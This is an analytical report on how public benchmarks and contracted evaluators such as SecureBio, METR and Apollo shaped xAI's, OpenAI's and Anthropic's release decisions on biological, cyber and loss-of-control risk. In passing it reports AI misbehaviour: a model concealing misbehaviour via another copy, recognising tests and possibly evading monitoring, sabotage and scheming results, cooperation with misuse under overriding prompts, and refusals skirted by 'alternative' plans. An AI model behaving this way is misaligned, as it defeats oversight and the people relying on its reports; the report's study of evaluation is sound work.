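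The thresholds make more sense as limits on the model that customers would use, with its safeguards on. xAI doesn't explicitly say which version it would test, but it says that its safeguards are adequate only if Grok's benchmark scores are within the thresholds. That condition would be pointless if the safeguards were off during testing. The safeguards xAI had in mind included refusal training, filters on questions and answers, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model's internal activity when it is about to produce something hazardous.

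On this reading, a low score could reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Suppose a model would get the reference virology score of 35.4% without safeguards, but it refuses questions at random and gets no credit for refusals. It would have to refuse 58% of the questions (1 − 15/35.4) to lower its score to 15%.

| Test | Reference model's score | Example threshold | Share of questions to refuse |
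|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 35.4% | 15% | 58% |
| WMDP, biology | 82.2% | 65% | 21% |
| Cybench | 35% | 30% | 14% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 55.3% | 50% | 10% |

WMDP and the virology test are poor tests of refusal because their builders left out the most sensitive material. A model could pass by refusing to answer legitimate virologists, and its score wouldn't show whether it also refuses a direct request for help with a weapon.

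xAI also wrote in the draft that the benefits of releasing a model could conceivably outweigh a risk that one benchmark had identified. The draft covered only models that were not yet in development, so it probably never applied to Grok 4, which began training in about September 2024, according to dates that xAI (2025) published in December.

### Two limits in the finished framework

xAI had promised an updated framework within three months, but it took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out in July that the model had no system card. The card and the framework are both dated 20 August.

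In that framework, xAI (2025) still listed the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, Cybench and BioLP-bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but set no thresholds for them. To be released, Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test that xAI had developed with SecureBio. Its rate of lying on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty, also had to be below 50%.

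For weapons, this design was better than the draft's because xAI now measured refusal with questions written for the purpose and measured knowledge with the safeguards removed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives scores of 60% on the text-only virology questions and 87% on WMDP's biology questions. These are far above the draft's thresholds of 15% and 65%, but they come from a model without safeguards, so they don't show that Grok 4 would have failed under the draft.

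Under the new arrangement, the public could also no longer see the decisive weapons test. SecureBio gained influence over the test by working with xAI. The company credits SecureBio, RAND and others with helping to identify the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that its filters are meant to block.

xAI wrote that it had put filters on biology topics because of Grok 4's strong biological capabilities, which it had measured with public benchmarks. This is the most direct connection in xAI's documents between a public benchmark and a safeguard. However, the framework of the same date already describes the filters, so xAI may have used the scores to justify a decision it had already made.

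It is also unclear from xAI's framework whether the 1-in-20 limit covers prompt injections, which are text meant to manipulate the system. In its report on Grok 4.1, xAI says the filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions asked directly, but 20% when the tester added a prompt injection. The model itself might have refused some of the questions the filter missed.

### How MASK identifies a lie

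The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK to measure honesty separately from accuracy, because a model that sincerely gives a wrong answer is mistaken rather than lying. The tester therefore has to establish what the model believes, which in practice means the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the conversation encourages a different one.

The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying about a fact is advantageous and records its response. The tester then asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral conversation to find out what the model believes, and compares the response with that belief.

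For example, the instructions might tell a model that it is the press officer of a tobacco company and must protect the company's reputation. A journalist then asks whether smoking causes lung cancer. If the model tells the journalist that it doesn't, but consistently says in neutral conversations that it does, MASK counts a lie. If the model declines to comment, it has not contradicted its belief, and MASK does not count a lie. (The example is invented.)

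xAI calculated the score as follows:

dishonesty rate = questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it / all questions

The denominator of the dishonesty rate includes questions on which the model has no consistent belief and therefore cannot lie. If a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of 1,000 questions and contradicts 430 of them, its dishonesty rate is 43%, but it lied on 54% of the questions where it could have. Evasive answers and unstable beliefs both make a model look more honest on this measure.

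### A limit of one in two

Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%. Grok 4.1 did worse, with 49% when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. All three results were below the 50% limit, but with 1,000 questions the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the 49% result doesn't establish that Grok 4.1's underlying rate was below half. Grok 4.1 could also lie only on questions where it had a consistent belief, so if those made up less than 98% of the total, it lied on more than half of them.

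xAI did not explain why it chose one half. The draft had already suggested 50% as an example, so the company evidently didn't pick the number to fit Grok 4's result. MASK deliberately puts models under pressure, and a 49% rate doesn't mean that Grok lies half the time in ordinary use. Even so, a limit that permits 499 lies in 1,000 questions is very lenient.

None of these model reports describes a release that the limit delayed. To make its models more honest, xAI added an instruction to Grok 4's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and trained Grok 4.1 to be honest. It credits both measures with reducing lying, although Grok 4.1 still lied more often than Grok 4.

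Later scores come from different versions of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a "modified version" of MASK and compares this with Grok 4's 43%, without describing the modification. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which xAI published under its new trading name, reports 0.67% on another version, MASK-Rectified. This version no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

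That correction is reasonable, since a model told to act as a press officer may be playing the role. But the new marking rule could account for most of the drop from 27% to below 1%. xAI has not published the same model's score under both rules, so the effect of the rule can't be separated from any change in the model. It has also stopped treating MASK as a condition for release and now calls the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

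### Honesty under pressure and loss of control

xAI used MASK as its only numerical limit for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The benchmark says little about the catastrophic form of that risk. A model that lies because its instructions push it to is being obedient, whereas people worried about loss of control fear a model that pursues aims of its own and hides them from its developer. Such a model could tell the truth about tobacco all day.

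xAI's own results support this criticism. The company suggests that Grok 4.20 scored better on MASK because it had become better at following instructions. It also reports that this made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. When a system prompt overrode the usual instructions, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. The same change apparently made the model look safer on MASK and less safe on misuse.

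There is still a case for using MASK, because people supervising an AI system need to be able to trust what it tells them, and greater accuracy doesn't guarantee greater honesty. In its frameworks, xAI argues that exact loss-of-control scenarios are speculative, so it measures tendencies such as deception that might make them worse. It also concedes that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. These arguments support including MASK among several tests, but they do little to justify making it the only one with a limit.

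xAI twice promised to add limits based on other benchmarks. The draft had included some, based on tests of a model's preferences. One would have required that Grok not tend to prefer outcomes that gave it coercive power. xAI dropped these tests from the August framework, and they don't appear in any of the model reports discussed here.

For Grok 4.20, xAI added a more relevant test, an automated audit that tests for sabotage in detailed scenarios. The model acted against xAI's interests in 4% of the relevant scenarios, down from 12% for Grok 4. xAI also gave outside testers an early version to examine for deception and scheming. The reports for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 contain no such audit.

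### Which tests stayed

The table shows the main public tests of dangerous capabilities and honesty in five of xAI's reports, with each model's entries taken from its own report. It leaves out Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model covered separately in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The last column comes from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Test | Draft's example limit | Grok 4 (Aug 2025) | Grok 4.1 (Nov 2025) | Grok 4.20 (Apr 2026) | Grok 4.5 (Jul 2026) | Grok 4.6 (Aug 2026) |
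|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | | | | | | |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60% | 61% | 54% | 66% | 67% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| WMDP, chemistry | – | 83% | 84% | 90% | 87% | 85% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 47% | 37% | – | – | – |
| LAB-Bench, protocols | 50% | – | 79% | 79% | 87% (open-ended) | 80% (open-ended) |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | – | – | – | – | 94% | 94% |
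| **Cybersecurity** | | | | | | |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | 79% | 84% | 91% | – | 90% |
| Cybench | 30% | 43% | 39% | 53% | – | – |
| CyberGym | – | – | – | – | 80% | 80% |
| CVE-Bench | – | – | – | – | – | 40% |
| **Manipulation** | | | | | | |
| MakeMeSay | – | 12% | 0% | 8% | – | – |
| **Loss of control** | | | | | | |
| MASK, dishonesty rate | 50% | 43% | 49% | 27% (modified) | 0.7% (rectified) | 1.9% (rectified) |

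Only the virology test and WMDP's biology and chemistry questions appear in the same form throughout. xAI replaced Cybench with tests based on real software flaws, as other developers had begun to do.

Small changes in these scores mean little. xAI gave Grok 4's virology score as 60% in two reports and 55% in the Grok 4.20 report, without explanation. It lowered Grok 4.5's CyberGym score from 80.4% to 79.0% in the following report, which made Grok 4.6's 79.7% a slight improvement instead of a slight decline. SecureBio has also recorded different scores for xAI's models on the virology test.

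Public benchmarks affected the conclusions xAI published, at least in cybersecurity. xAI argued that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase cyber risk because its Cybench score did not exceed the current frontier. Anthropic had reported 100% on Cybench two months earlier, so the comparison was correct. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can be dangerous without being the most capable one.

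xAI began measuring persuasion with MakeMeSay starting with Grok 4, before its frameworks treated manipulation as a separate risk. It later gave "harmful manipulation" its own section in the Grok 4.20 report and made it one of four main risk domains in its June 2026 framework. But it published no test of manipulation in the two reports that followed the framework.

### Thresholds without numbers

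Laws and official codes increasingly shaped the frameworks. xAI wrote the December 2025 version to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. This version kept the August limits and benchmarks and added that pre-release reviews would consider results such as WMDP scores.

The June 2026 framework (xAI, 2026) is much vaguer. It names no public benchmark and gives no numerical threshold. It says that xAI "may utilize" public and internal benchmarks, and that the final decision reflects an overall judgement of the evidence. It covers four domains taken from the code of practice for the EU's AI Act: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

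Yet xAI continued to describe its models as below thresholds. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), xAI launched Grok 4.5 in early July. The model's report, dated 14 July, calls the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry "sub-threshold". The report for Grok 4.6 goes further and says that model scored below the framework's safety thresholds.

Readers can't check this, because the published framework contains no such numbers. xAI may have internal ones. If it has a threshold for the virology test, Grok 4.6's result implies it is above 67%, about three times the expert average and more than four times the draft's example. The result isn't directly comparable with the draft's example, since xAI tested Grok 4.6 without safeguards, but 67% would still be a very permissive limit on knowledge.

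Grok 4.6 is the latest Grok model with a report. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) says Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November, when Musk was planning a limited rollout.

### Dan Hendrycks's two roles

Three of the six public tests that xAI named in its August 2025 framework are connected to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI. He co-authored MASK and the Virology Capabilities Test, and WMDP comes from his Center. xAI may therefore have chosen these tests on the advice of someone it already trusted, rather than because they had become well known or were better than the alternatives.

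The dates give this explanation some support. In the February draft, xAI quoted scores from the Virology Capabilities Test two months before the test came out. xAI also included MASK, which came out in March, and cited it under a different title, *Beyond Truthfulness*. Someone involved in the projects had presumably told xAI about them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used an early version of the virology test, but there is no comparable sign that other developers had MASK in advance. Hendrycks's role could explain why xAI adopted MASK so early and made it a condition for release, but not why xAI also chose tests from groups he doesn't run, including Stanford's Cybench, FutureHouse's LAB-Bench and OpenAI's MakeMeSay.

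The idea of benchmark limits does not depend on him either, since METR has written a template framework that also uses them. Public benchmarks are an obvious choice for a limit that outsiders can check. But METR's template is a suggestion to other organisations, whereas xAI applied a benchmark limit to its own releases.

### How much one company can prove

xAI's experience proves that a benchmark builder can get a public test into a company's rules for releasing a model. It doesn't prove that the rule changed a release. The draft's thresholds never took effect, and the MASK limit lasted about ten months without any published case of a model failing it.

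Public benchmarks had a more lasting effect on xAI's reports than on its rules. xAI published virology and WMDP scores for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 even though its current framework names neither test. Continuing to publish a familiar score places little burden on a company, while a limit on that score could force it to delay a product.

The xAI case is weak evidence about other developers because xAI relied on benchmark numbers more than most companies and had a leading benchmark builder as an adviser. The documents also don't show how much of the influence on xAI came from the published tests and how much from the people who wrote them. Better evidence would come from a developer with no ties to benchmark builders that adopted a public benchmark as a limit and then held back a model that failed it.

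## What private testing under agreement adds

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers can run themselves, and also tests unreleased models under agreement with OpenAI. Because it does both, its reports show fairly clearly what such an agreement adds.

### Eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The content filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off, but the models could still refuse such questions themselves.

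The later version scored 52.0% on the full Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded and higher than that of every virologist in the human baseline. Anyone with the questions could have measured this score after release. SecureBio also used three unpublished knowledge tests, and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol two months later gives scores for two of them.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5, unreleased version | GPT-5.6 Sol, without the Codex harness |
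|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52% | 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56% | 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on selected dangerous viruses | 65% | – |
| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a few specialists have | 53% | 68% |

The private tests cover some of what SecureBio left out of the virology test. One is about general molecular biology. The pathogen test comes closer to the hazardous material because it concerns viruses that a panel of experts considered especially worrying, which gives SecureBio an obvious reason not to publish it.

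World-Class Bio has 96 questions. The model writes its own answers, and the marking scheme lists points that an answer must and must not contain. Sol beat an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 by 15 points on this test but by only two on the better-known virology test, so a reader who saw only the virology results would have missed most of the change. Some of the 15 points may reflect late improvements to GPT-5.5. SecureBio later reported that Sol was about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 had by then scored about 59%.

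SecureBio also gave GPT-5.5 practical tasks. One set, called ABLE, follows nine steps in redesigning a protein with specialised biology software. The model explicitly refused in every run of the planning step, but then often researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original task. A tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that the model gave no help.

Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the models. They found that the models usually withheld practical detail but gave high-level direction, and that a harmless-sounding explanation could weaken a refusal. In one exchange, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that was still unpublished. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the expert corrected it.

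SecureBio concluded that the refusals probably limited the help available to novices, but experienced people might still benefit when planning their work. It had not systematically tried to break the safeguards, so it was unsure how well they would hold up. These conclusions depend on the judgement of three people and are hard to compare with those of other testers, but they are closer to what a developer needs to know than another percentage score would be.

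### Testing a model that doesn't refuse

Refusals made some of the GPT-5.5 results hard to interpret. SecureBio sometimes corrects for refusals by scoring only the questions a model answers, but this can inflate the score of a model that answers very few. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test by this measure, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio could also test a helpful-only version. The launch candidate refused a task that tests whether a model could help someone get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, but the helpful-only version set a new high score on it. An outsider with a customer's access would have seen only the refusal. The difference matters if someone bypasses the model's refusal training, or steals the model and removes that training.

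Contracted cybersecurity tests of Sol used a similar arrangement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers a version without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers. Irregular reported that this version could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in several real systems, but warned readers not to treat the result as a measure of the released product.

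Testing with the filters off can't show how well the finished product protects people, so SecureBio tested Sol's biology safeguards after OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations. Sol answered 99% of the safe questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models on this test refuse more than 90%.

It is unclear how much these results affected OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI treated Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, as "High" in biological and chemical risk, and released them with corresponding safeguards. SecureBio's summary covers only Sol, so it can't explain the rating for all three.

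### Who pays SecureBio

SecureBio gets some of its money from the companies it assesses. In *SecureBio AI*, a review of the previous year, SecureBio directors Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report that it licenses its tests to several leading developers and has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio also has a contract with the US government's CAISI and is part of another for the EU's AI Office.

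Mueller and Donoughe don't give the amounts, but Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records an earlier grant of $37,000 for a study of how groups of experts perform on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The industry also helped pay for the test. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists it among the projects the Forum supported through the AI Safety Fund. Developers' money can therefore help fund a public benchmark, as had already happened with FrontierMath.

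SecureBio has published rules to protect its independence. It accepts money to cover the costs of some assessments and promises to disclose which ones. Payment never depends on the results. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

The rules also make it harder to train a model on the answers. SecureBio keeps some questions from everyone outside the organisation and checks whether models do worse on them. When it runs its private tests for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores.

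These rules should prevent a developer from buying a better score, but they do less to limit its power to stop inviting SecureBio. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside testers depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They also cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. SecureBio's mix of funders reduces that danger, although nobody can tell by how much without knowing the size of each contribution.

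SecureBio has another conflict of interest, because it helps build some of the safeguards it may later test. Mueller and Donoughe report that it gave developers datasets to train on and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their training data, and that several leading models used them.

The 66% refusal rate is some evidence that SecureBio will publish a result its client would probably rather not see. I'd trust its scores.

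 What is harder to judge is the work that never happens, since the developers decide which models SecureBio sees and for how long.

### When two testers get different scores

SpaceXAI reported a score of 67% for Grok 4.6 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio's score for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 54%, so Grok 4.6 appears to be about 13 points ahead.

That lead may not be real. xAI describes the problems as multimodal, which suggests it included the questions with images, but it doesn't give the number of questions or the answer format. The answer format alone can make a difference this large, as it did for OpenAI's o3.

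Several sets of questions also share the test's name, including an early version and a text-only one. xAI has an internal companion test called Biosecurity VCT, on which Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%. A fair comparison of the testers would need scores for the same Grok model on the same questions in the same format.

There is a closer comparison for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks written by METR. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than the starting code, and 1 means that it matched METR's reference solution. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, compares results on the same part of the benchmark:

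| Model | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | Anthropic | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | METR | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.24 |

The gap between the two testers' scores is ten times the gap between the two models' scores. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, which is plausible because METR wrote the tasks and had a lot of practice with them, but he could not confirm it. He also says that he chose bad examples, so this gap is probably larger than usual.

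The number of attempts allowed can matter just as much. A model that solves a task one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

Even the same tester can report different results for the same model. Irregular first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. In its later report on GPT-6 Astra, it put Sol's result at 34 of 226, or 15%.

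An outside tester may also ask harder questions. In xAI's own tests, Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous biology requests. The company LatchBio then gave it 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid the hazard, for example in mislabelled files. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok refused 59.2% of these and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks. xAI presented this as a success because no other model scored above 50% on both. But Grok failed to refuse about four in ten of the disguised tasks, and readers could not have inferred this from xAI's own figure.

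### Which evidence counted for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model covered by the same report. The company had used both public and private biology tests.

Two of the ten tests listed by the Future of Life Institute, the Virology Capabilities Test and part of LAB-Bench, were public benchmarks. The private ones included the trial in which people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, attempts by Deloitte experts to get dangerous help from the model, and a set of long virology tasks. SecureBio helped develop the long tasks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which describes their use on a later Claude model. SecureBio therefore influenced Anthropic's testing through both a published benchmark and private work.

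The public benchmarks probably didn't lead Anthropic to treat Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic had already said, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. Anthropic also described the virology test as saturated in the Claude 4 report. High scores on these tests could add to its concern about Opus 4, but they couldn't reassure it about Sonnet 4.

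The acquisition trial is the most likely source of that reason. Anthropic's threshold concerned help for people with basic technical training, and the trial measured how much the model helped people, while the benchmarks measured what it knew. But the trial had the confusing 125% threshold that Ho and Berg criticised. Stein-Perlman complains that Anthropic mostly doesn't explain its thresholds or say which tests its conclusion depended on.

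Anthropic would probably have made the same decision without either public benchmark. This doesn't show that contracted testing determined the decision, because Deloitte's work was one part of the evidence and Anthropic has not shown how much weight it gave that work.

Stein-Perlman doubts that test results affect companies' safeguards much. Opus 4 is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic added protections after it could no longer rule out the danger. But the company acted on the tests as a group, and outsiders can't tell what would have happened if one result had been different.

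### Deception and autonomy

Contracted testers might have more influence where no public benchmark exists, because they can introduce a new kind of test. The best example is Apollo Research's work on scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge.

OpenAI's spring 2025 report on o3 covers deception and scheming only through Apollo's tests, according to the Future of Life Institute. Deception wasn't one of the four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework, and it isn't one of the three OpenAI has tracked since 2025. Without Apollo, the report might well have left the subject out.

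Apollo's tests had a partial public alternative. A technical paper had described similar scheming tests in 2024, before the o3 report, so other researchers could already study the method. MASK, the public honesty benchmark, came out in March 2025, but it doesn't test for scheming. The agreement with OpenAI put Apollo's tests in the developer's own report.

Other developers did not depend on Apollo in the same way. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's tests and about 30 pages of Anthropic's own work on deception, hidden goals and related behaviour. Google DeepMind ran and published twelve of its own tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo may have encouraged both companies to take up the subject, but their reports don't establish that.

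For autonomy, the outside advice clearly came before the public benchmark. METR had advised Anthropic on its autonomy tests by September 2023 and released RE-Bench in 2024. Google DeepMind later used RE-Bench to test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could speed up AI research.

METR's work on o3 is weaker evidence for the claim because it gave readers a second opinion on a domain that OpenAI already covered. OpenAI had listed autonomy as a risk in 2023 and ran five tests of its own on AI research ability.

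METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, checking the company's reasoning as well as its scores, which no benchmark could do. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first real audits of a leading AI company and place it at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so their opinion isn't entirely independent.

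Even a contracted tester may have too little access to rule out some risks. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed that the model reasoned about the test it was taking. OpenAI had also reported cases in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR worried that further training might only teach models to evade monitoring better. It argued that an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

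METR wants developers to be able to share technical details with outside testers in confidence. This would probably produce better assessments, but the public would have to take more of the evidence on trust.

### How the two kinds of test compare

Contracted tests reach few developers. In the model reports that the Future of Life Institute examined in July 2025, outside evaluations took up about five of 31 pages in OpenAI's report, two of 122 in Anthropic's and half a page of 17 in Google DeepMind's. The institute listed none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

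Outsiders can include those companies in their tests if they have suitable questions and ordinary access to the models. For example, xAI had published no model report for Grok 3, but *ABC-Bench* reports that the model averaged 53% on SecureBio's practical biology tasks, compared with 24% for biologists with PhDs and coding experience.

| | Public benchmarks | Contracted tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Expensive to write (over $200,000 for WMDP) but cheap to run on each new model | Experts must spend time on every model, including about 22 hours of conversation for GPT-5.5 |
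| **Access** | Outsiders get the same access as customers; developers can run the tests on unreleased models | Unreleased models, often without filters and sometimes without refusal training, but perhaps only for a week |
| **Secrecy** | The method is public, and often the questions are too | Questions and contract terms are mostly private; publication depends on the agreement |
| **Comparability** | Anyone can compare the scores, but formats and set-ups often differ | Good between models that one tester has run in the same way; outsiders can't repeat the test |
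| **Reach across developers** | Any released model, even if its developer reports nothing | Mostly a few developers that choose to take part |
| **Power to add a domain** | Weak: the main domains came first, though WMDP made chemistry easier to report | Stronger: Apollo brought deception into OpenAI's report, and METR's early advice helped shape Anthropic's autonomy tests |
| **Power to change a decision** | xAI made MASK a condition of release, but published no case of a model failing it | Deloitte's work was part of the evidence on Claude Opus 4, with unknown weight |

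## Whether a high score means a dangerous model

Developers report benchmark scores under headings such as biological risk, but a benchmark measures which questions a model can answer, while the risk depends on what a person could do with the model's help. Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on the biology benchmarks probably adds little to the danger, but that a high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model can outscore experts and still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. Li and colleagues said much the same about WMDP when they published it.

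At least one developer's framework fits this reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The policy lists WMDP and LAB-Bench as preliminary tests, and its most ambitious in-depth tests involve laboratory work by people with and without a model.

### When a low score is reassuring

A low score is reassuring only if the benchmark covers something an attacker would need. A model that can't troubleshoot a virology experiment might still help someone plan a purchase or avoid attention, and none of the three main biology benchmarks measures those abilities.

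The tester also has to get the model to show what it knows. Refusals, a badly chosen answer format or too few attempts can give a capable model a low score. Model reports often don't give enough detail to rule this out. Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result creates extra work.

A hypothetical example shows why weak elicitation makes low scores less reliable to a greater degree than high scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. With thorough elicitation, 95 of the dangerous models and 540 of the 900 harmless ones score high. With weak elicitation, only 60 of the dangerous models and 360 of the harmless ones do.

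| Elicitation | Dangerous models among the low scorers | Dangerous models among the high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 5 of 365 (1.4%) | 95 of 635 (15%) |
| Weak | 40 of 580 (6.9%) | 60 of 420 (14%) |

Weak testing barely changes how likely a high-scoring model is to be dangerous. But a model that scores low on a weak test is five times as likely to be dangerous as one that scores low on a stronger test. Since 10% of all the models were dangerous, a low score on a weak test offers little reassurance.

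Finally, the model people use has to be no more capable than the one tested. *Deep Ignorance* gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models, then gave the models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The models did well when given the relevant abstract, so a model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to use it when a search tool finds it. The researchers point out that this adds limited danger, because a person could read the search results without the model.

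People can also retrain a model they have downloaded. The researchers used circuit breakers, one of the safeguards in xAI's draft framework, to suppress the same knowledge in an ordinary model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the effect. Models that had never seen the material resisted retraining much longer, through 10,000 steps on papers about biological threats. A low score is therefore better evidence of safety if the model never learned the material than if its developer suppressed it afterwards.

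### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models with high scores help beginners. They chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI based on their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and two parts of LAB-Bench, so the trial is a fairly direct check on what those scores predict.

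The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. The models ran without their usual content filters.

From June to August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus commonly used in gene therapy. They received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

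The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered them.

AI may have helped with individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

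Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range, which runs from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than double the chance. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

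The participants' records suggest why high benchmark scores didn't lead to more success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because technique is easier to learn by watching. Experts who know the right terms write benchmark questions, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a bad answer. Training people to use AI better might help, although participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

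### What the trial rules out

Before the trial, the team assumed that about 40% of the AI group (about 31 people) would complete the core tasks, while specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 27% (about 21 people). Only four succeeded. The trial therefore rules out the large effect that many people expected from mid-2025 models under these conditions. It also makes an average gain of more than 2.6 times per task unlikely.

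A smaller gain could still be serious, and the trial could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial also provides no evidence about experienced biologists, who might get more out of the same models.

The conditions could bias the result either way. The team supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work, which made the tasks easier than a real attempt. But Ho and Berg had warned that such trials may be too short and their participants less determined than an attacker.

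The result is also out of date for judging 2026 models. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in August 2025, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's final week. SecureBio's best recorded score on the Virology Capabilities Test has since risen by about ten points. Hong and colleagues also point to newer AI systems built for biology that make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. Such mistakes were one of the main problems in their trial. These improvements could make a large practical difference, but the trial is a reason not to assume that from scores alone.

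The AI industry helped pay for the trial through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the design, but had no authority over it.

### Questions that give away their answers

A high score can also come from flaws in the test. Someone who knew no biology would score 46% on WMDP's biology section by always picking the longest of the four options, according to *Deep Ignorance*. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had earlier reported a figure of 42%, and also reported that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct.

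*Deep Ignorance* then tested three models by showing them the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the score expected from guessing. All three chose the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed independently.

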